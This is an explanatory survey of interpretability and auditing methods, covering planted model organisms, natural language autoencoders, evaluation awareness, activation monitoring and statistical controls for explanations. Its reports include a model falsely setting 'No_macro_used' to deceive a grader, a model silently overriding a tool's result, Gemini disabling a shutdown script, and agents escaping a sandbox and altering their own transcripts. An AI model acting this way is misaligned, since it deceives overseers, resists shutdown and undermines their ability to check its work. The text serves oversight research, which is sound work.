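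Planting a behaviour can also make an audit harder. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) showed that the training can damage a model's other abilities. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They retrained 80 of the Pando models, which had originally learned their rules by imitating correct answers. The new versions learned the same rules from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

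The original Pando models kept 85.7% of Gemma's chat-quality score, and their reasoning on mathematics problems was easy to distinguish from Gemma's. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The more a model's knowledge and chat quality recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. The damage may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando. It also affected simple questioning, and one original model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision.

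Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from another collection, which had harmless quirks. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. These are correlations, so they do not prove that damage makes the logit lens fail. But an auditing tool can evidently look better or worse depending on the test models' training.

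To make planted behaviours more realistic, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO and then moving the model part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

W stands for the model's weights, and q = 1 leaves the trained model unchanged. In one example, the planted behaviour was just as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it became too rare only at 0.6 or below. As q fell, accuracy on medical questions recovered from 82% to as much as 97% of the original model's level.

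Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, which seems to contradict Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, mixing made the reasoning look less like the original model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added conversations. Those models already had hardly any readable traces in their activations, so there was little for mixing to remove. Whether mixing helps seems to depend on the type of training.

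Each medical model had one of three planted biases. It diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients or gave Asian patients low doses. An agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that the bias had affected. The agent did best on race and worst on age. Sparse autoencoders, a relative of the logit lens and steering towards honesty all helped with race, but steering made the results for age worse. Simple questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

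Whether more realistic models were easier or harder to audit depended on the planted behaviour. Among models biased by race, those that kept more of their medical accuracy produced more bias-related words when the researchers decoded their activations (correlation 0.49), but among models biased by gender, those that kept more of their chat quality produced fewer (−0.40). A developer therefore can't correct for unrealistic test models by adjusting a tool's success rate by a fixed amount, because the direction of the error can differ between behaviours.

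## What have explanations found in current models before release?

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they can check the auditor's answer against it, but a new model's faults arise by accident, so nobody has a list of them to check against. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's activations in text, in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These descriptions may be wrong, so each finding needs other supporting evidence.

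### Turning an activation into text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them the activation verbaliser and the activation reconstructor. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers record its activations h at one token in a middle or late layer, scaled to length 1.
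2. The verbaliser V receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. It never sees the text itself.
3. The reconstructor R reads only the description and produces its own version of the activations, R(z).
4. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to bring R(z) closer to h. They also use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

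Both models therefore train on the same loss, the average squared error of the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z = V(h)

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose h is (1, 0) for texts about horses and (0, 1) for texts about cars, and both are equally common. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for horses and (0.2, 0.8) for cars, the squared error is 0.08 and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

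But the FVE would be the same if the verbaliser always swapped the words "car" and "horse", as long as the reconstructor had learned the swap. The loss doesn't compare the description with the text or with what the model computed. It doesn't require the description to be readable either. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text although the FVE kept rising.

The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write Opus 4.5's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the finished descriptions still miss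 20% to 40% of the variance. They may also retain some of Opus 4.5's guesses about how language models work, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases.

To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information does not depend on the exact wording. But if the descriptions used "horse" to mean "car" and vice versa, the swap would survive translation, and only a comparison with known facts could reveal it. The researchers made such comparisons in five tests where they knew what information the activations should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models studied, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 in a classification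 test.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word doesn't seem to have prompted the switch, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations that had each switched to a different language, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

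The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model could do well on these by guessing the user's "real" language from slight cues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

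This check does not rely on the NLA or on activations, so it independently supports the explanation of where the behaviour came from. Retraining without the faulty examples would test the cause more directly. An auditor might also have suspected the training data from the replies alone. The NLA added evidence of how early the other language appeared, which suggested something more systematic than a slip at the start of the answer.

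### A calculation that ignored the tool

Anthropic's automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one example, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

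The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and later used this answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was processing the problem. In the graph, this feature influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output.

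The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it can't show whether the model planned to deceive, because a feature for "ends in 91" would be active either way.

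### Unwritten reasoning about a grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and set the variable "No_macro_used" to "True" in its script. The NLA descriptions included reasoning about a presumed grader and about using the variable to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output.

Anyone who reads the script can confirm that the model broke the rule and added a false statement, but its motive is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning further in a simple experiment with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always chose an odd number. With it, the model almost always chose an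 even one and never mentioned the reward. However, the NLA descriptions included both the reward for even numbers and the possibility that the situation was a test.

To find out whether this information affected the answer, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction Δ. They added this to the model's activations at a single token, just after the formula:

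h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction, and all its answers were still numbers.

An earlier test of the same method used a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit in the description to a mouse made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. The reward experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not mention odd numbers.

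The experiment supports the finding about Mythos Preview only indirectly, because it used a different model and a much simpler task. The behaviour was also fragile. The share of even answers changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that an NLA can pick up information about rewards that affects an answer, but not that Mythos Preview set the variable to mislead a grader.

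### Signs that a model recognises a test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude resorts to blackmail. The result means little if the model recognises the situation as a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and until recently they could detect it mainly when a model wrote about it. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

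There is no record of how the model interpreted the situation, so this description can't be compared with the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions become more common when they should. They selected 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used a grading model to judge whether the NLA description of each token referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being evaluated if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

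By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The figure for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai was below 1%. The method flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were about designing evaluations.

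This comparison isn't enough by itself, because test problems also differ from ordinary requests in style. The verbaliser might recognise that style and add the word "evaluation", even if the model under study had drawn no such conclusion. The researchers therefore made two other comparisons:

- **Steering.** They computed a direction from prompts that told the model it was being tested and matching prompts that did not. In six evaluations, adding this direction to the activations raised measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
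- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone with a puzzling laboratory result. Measured awareness was equal or lower in all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The prompts stayed the same in the steering experiment, so their style cannot explain the change. But the researchers inserted the direction themselves. The result shows that the NLA's explanations can include this information when it is present, and is weaker evidence of how often it is present without steering.

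Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, and with a 1% chance, about 39% would. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

A low figure is not reassuring either. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so they could easily miss the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

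Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would be simpler. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the question may lead the model to notice clues it had not put together earlier, and a deceptive model might lie.

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can considerably change the outcome of an audit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

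### False details in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often include made-up details. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To find out when this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the Opus 4.6 NLA to ordinary texts. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims that could be checked against each text and judge whether they were true.

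The NLA's claims about a text's general subject were right more often than its claims about names, quotations or other details. For example, it correctly identified the subject of a text about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

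The loss helps explain why false details survive training. Naming the wrong chronicle can still improve the reconstruction because it indicates that the text is about Korean history. In a test that removed claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, and removing related false claims harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly the same throughout training, so a higher FVE does not mean that a description contains fewer of them.

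All these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter most in an audit are about the model's reasoning, and these may be wrong more or less often than claims about the text. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation, and that the verbaliser may invent the reasoning that a monitor is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise both problems. They also raise the possibility that a model holds some information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, in a form it cannot put into words, so an NLA might miss it.

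### Results in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 auditing game, whose hidden objective was to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. The model had learned about 52 such biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and acted on 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if it went beyond listing the model's odd habits and established that the model knew they exploited biases in reward models.

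Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits and then found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not what connected them.

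The improvement is large in relative terms, but a single audit would still miss the objective at least 85% of the time. If the runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would give about a 75% chance of at least one correct report. The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

Several choices also made the task easier for the NLA:

- The researchers trained it on general text, but it started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. Auditors of a real model could do the same.
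- They read activations from a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the general concept, and auditors of a new model would not know which layer to choose.
- They changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This is reasonable, since the question was what the model knew, but it favours methods that provide such evidence.

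NLAs did not help when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. With access to all the training data, they did worse because they mostly searched data from later stages, and the NLA improved their results. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found in any condition.

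The computation required limits how widely auditors can use the method. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and long transcripts are common in real audits. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage of NLA training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

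### How much weight developers give to internal evidence

In December 2025, five months before the NLA paper, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now looks for methods that help with specific safety problems and measures progress by how well those methods work. Nanda and colleagues explain that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, which did not show whether they were useful. When the team tested them on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

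Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest method first, which may not involve the model's internals. Their team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused because it could not both finish its task and shut down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

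This worked because the written reasoning was informative, and developers are now less sure that it will remain so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models reveal complicated reward hacks mainly because they need to work them out in writing, a model that can work out more without writing will reveal fewer of them.

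Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly is more urgent because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Investigating misbehaviour often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

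Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. The alignment assessment is one of four grounds for this claim. The others are experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how these models were trained. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

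Investigators still depend heavily on written records, as an incident at OpenAI showed in July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators relied mainly on the agents' own transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the published reports do not mention any examination of the main model's internals, and accepts that this was partly because the available tools were not ready for such a case. Written reasoning would still have been useful, since OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

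OpenAI does use internal evidence in its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. In the later layers, a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a human responds. A probe needs far less computation than an NLA, but it can detect only the kinds of activity it was built to recognise. In November 2026, OpenAI also began letting four outside organisations assess its models on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the interpretability company Goodfire as one of them.

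OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches to measuring alignment: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke misbehaviour. A developer could carry out all three by studying only what a model writes and does. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for fixed tests, and OpenAI discusses it together with how well the results of those tests carry over to real use.

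## What controls does an explanation need before it counts as evidence?

An explanation is evidence of a flaw only if the method would probably have given a different result for a model without that flaw. Heatmaps of cats and dogs did not meet this condition in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), where they highlighted a watermark even in networks trained without watermarked images. Analysts need controls, which are comparisons where they already know the flaw is absent, to find out whether a method meets the condition.

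### A check that can fail

Suppose an analyst suspects the horse model from earlier, f = 2·shape + 5·tag + 1·shape·tag, but doesn't know the formula. The model answers "horse" above 4 points. A well-designed check has four steps:

1. Write down the suspected dependence and the result that would refute it. If the model relies more on the tag than on the horse, removing the tag from a tagged horse should lower the score by more than half, so a smaller drop would refute the suspicion.
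2. Apply the explanation method to the model and to a comparison model known to lack the flaw, using the same pictures. The model 8·shape also gives a tagged horse 8 points. Integrated Gradients, starting from an empty picture, assigns 5.5 points to the tag in the suspect model and 0 in the comparison model.
3. Intervene on both. Without the tag, the suspect model's score falls from 8 to 2, and the comparison model's stays at 8.
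4. Test both on fresh pictures in which tag and label disagree. The suspect model misses untagged horses and labels tagged cars as horses, while the comparison model gets both right.

Any step after the first could have undermined the suspicion. If the tag had received 5.5 points in both models, the attribution would have been no reason to suspect either. New pictures matter because an analyst who has browsed hundreds of heatmaps will have based the suspicion on the oddest ones, some of which look odd by chance.

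The analyst should also decide in advance how to intervene. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them, and whether the analyst measures the score of the predicted class or the correct one. Someone who chooses these settings after seeing the results can usually find a combination that supports the explanation.

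The comparison model is often the hardest part to obtain, because training it requires data without the artefact. A network with random weights is much easier to make, and it can't have learned to rely on the tag because it has learned nothing.

### Randomising a network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a method's heatmaps depend on a network's training. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. If the heatmaps hardly change, the method can't help anyone find out what a network has learned.

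Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test because its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. The heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers measured it. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several layers, but the correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. These results differ because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In a linear model with a baseline of zero and four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, learned weights of 3, 1, 2 and −1 give attributions of 0, 0, 2 and −1. Random weights of −1, 2, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −2 and 1. A heatmap of absolute values is identical in both cases, although every nonzero attribution has changed sign.

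Other researchers soon disputed what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so accurate heatmaps for a trained and a random network might both highlight it. So they combined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one, so it passed. They suspect that the test, done carefully, is too easy to pass to distinguish between methods.

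In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomization. A method that returned pure noise would score almost perfectly, because two noise patterns don't resemble each other. Plain gradients are noisy, which improves their score. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the 30 patches that each method rated highest, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the patches that mattered to the output much better than plain gradients did.

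Binder and colleagues argue that an accurate heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the picture. Suppose one group of neurons in the last intact layer is ten times as active as another of the same size. By their formula, if the active group contributes positively to a neuron in the next layer, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. They accept the basic idea of the randomisation test but recommend using it only to decide whether randomising has any effect on the explanation.

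Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap between methods then shrank only slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on the similarity index for one network. The other version avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel and calculates

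(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

where ξ is the entropy of a heatmap's scores, a measure of how complex the heatmap is. No method came out best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The test is still in use, though *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the visual similarity index because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

Sarpong and Commey call weight-randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A heatmap can change completely when a network's weights are randomised and still look the same for two trained networks, only one of which relies on a watermark. A random network therefore can't replace the sound comparison model in step 2, but it can show how much of a result comes from the network's design. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop with the highest attribution changed the network's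 decision in about half of all steps. This supports the attributions less than it seems to, because random versions of the networks also changed their decisions. For one design, the trained network changed its decision only about 1.7 times as often as the random one, compared with 3.5 times or more for other designs.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places are unrelated to the photographs and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass.

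*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar weakness, and proposes a statistical test. The analyst measures how well an explanation fits the trained network, applies the same method to B randomised copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies with an equal or better fit) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

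The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the classifier did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than on the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words themselves, so a classifier can recognise a negative review even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Beating guesswork would normally count as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, but it isn't enough here. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

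Features from sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with features from a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, automated scoring rated autoencoder features from random-weight language models about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature with a clear description is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something relevant to its task.

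The right control depends on the claim. Comparing the model with a copy that has random weights can show that a finding depends on training. To show that it depends on the last stage of training, the analyst needs a copy of the model saved before that stage.

### What would make an explanation correct?

These controls test whether an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not whether it supports the conclusion a user wants to draw. Haufe and colleagues object that researchers often design the algorithm first and then treat its output as the definition of importance. Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, never specify which features LIME should highlight, so nobody can show that it highlighted the wrong ones.

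Haufe and colleagues propose starting with a formal requirement. Their main example is the statistical association property:

if the method gives feature xⱼ importance, then xⱼ is statistically associated with the target y

Many popular methods fail because they give importance to suppressors, such as the blank corner of the medical scan. This matters for fairness too, because an attribution to an applicant's sex looks the same whether a hiring model is discriminating or using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature.

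Haufe and colleagues suggest developing explanation methods in six steps: find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data where the right answer is known, and only then improve other qualities such as robustness. One existing benchmark of this kind adds artificial lesions to brain scans. They acknowledge that such tests can't cover everything that happens in practice, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a method is faulty.

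The association property is only a necessary condition, as its proponents say. A method that ignored the model and highlighted every feature correlated with the label would satisfy it. The property also rules out features that are informative only in combination. If income and savings were always equal for people who repay and always opposite for people who default, the property would forbid giving either any importance, even if the model depended entirely on the pair.

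Formal definitions don't settle how researchers should run and report their experiments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., June 2026) calls for shared standards for research on models' internal workings. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

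Their suggested guidelines include running a method on random models, testing on random samples of data instead of selected examples, reporting failures and confirming claims by intervention. They give the example of auditing a model that looks for signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. Its developers claim to have found the responsible components by altering the symptoms in the text and then restoring each component's original activations. Before accepting this, the auditors check that the altered descriptions still read naturally. They also check that the model labels fewer of them urgent, because otherwise there would be no lost behaviour to restore.

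Lan and colleagues also want a public platform for failed replications and other small results, with each claim linked to the experiments behind it. The platform is still a proposal and has no users. They warn that passing a checklist does not make a study correct.

### How often is a flag right?

Even a method that passes these controls will sometimes flag a sound model. Suppose 10% of models rely on an artefact, and a heatmap method flags 80% of those and 40% of the clean ones. An intervention then tests every flagged model. It confirms 90% of the models with an artefact and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. For 1,000 models, the numbers are:

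| | With artefact | Clean | Share with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by the heatmap | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Flagged and confirmed | 72 | 18 | 80% |

A flag alone is wrong more than four times out of five because clean models are so much more common. Each check multiplies the odds of an artefact by

(share of flawed models it flags) / (share of clean models it flags)

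The odds start at 1 to 9. The heatmap doubles them to 2 to 9, and the intervention then multiplies them by 18, bringing them to 4 to 1. The intervention contributes more mainly because it rarely flags a clean model; its higher detection rate makes little difference.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. If the heatmap highlights a bright tag because it is bright, and cutting the tag out leaves a disruptive hole, both checks will tend to fail on the same clean models. If the intervention wrongly confirmed 25% of the flagged clean models instead of 5%, it would confirm 90 of them, and only 44% of the confirmed models would have an artefact. If the second check were instead another heatmap method that flagged exactly the same models as the first, the share with an artefact would stay at 18%, so agreement between similar methods is much weaker evidence than it seems.

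The extra check also lets more flawed models through. The heatmap misses 20 of the 100, and the intervention wrongly rules out another 8, for a total of 28.

### What does finding nothing show?

An analyst can show that a model relies on a tag by finding some pictures where removing only the tag changes the answer. The analyst would have to rule out every possible artefact, including those nobody has thought of, to show that the model relies on none. A search that finds no artefact is therefore evidence only about the pictures, features and changes that the analyst tried.

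An intervention can also miss a dependence that it tests directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two internal components, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either of them is 1. If both components detect the tag, switching off either one changes nothing because the other is enough. An analyst who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would reveal the dependence, and so would switching on A in an untagged picture, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

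Lan and colleagues warn that a feature labelled with a concept may stay inactive in some cases where the concept is present. If a "tag" feature activates on only 70% of tagged pictures, its inactivity on a new picture does not mean that the picture has no tag. They recommend measuring this percentage before relying on the label.

How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on the miss rate m, the share of flawed models in which the method finds nothing. If p is the share of models with a flaw and f is the share of clean models that the method flags, then

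P(flaw | nothing found) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f))

In the example with 1,000 models, the heatmap misses 20 flawed models and correctly passes 540 clean ones. An unflagged model therefore has a 3.6% chance of an artefact, down from 10% before the test. If the miss rate were 60% instead of 20%, the chance would still be 10%, and a negative result would provide no evidence.

Audits of language models can have far higher miss rates. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game in at most 15% of runs. Even if such an agent never raised a false alarm, with a miss rate of 85% a negative report would lower a 10% suspicion of a hidden objective only to 8.6%. A positive report would prove that there was one, given no false alarms.

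Planted flaws are the usual way to measure a method's miss rate, but it takes many of them to show that the rate is low. A method that misses 5% of flaws still has about a 5% chance of finding all of them if 59 are planted. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, developers therefore need at least 59 independent successes and no failures.

People who use explanations to check a model have to test the whole procedure, including the person or agent who interprets the results, on flaws as subtle and varied as those they worry about. A miss rate measured on pictures with hospital tags doesn't apply to pictures with blurred backgrounds, or to pictures in which the artefact doesn't appear.
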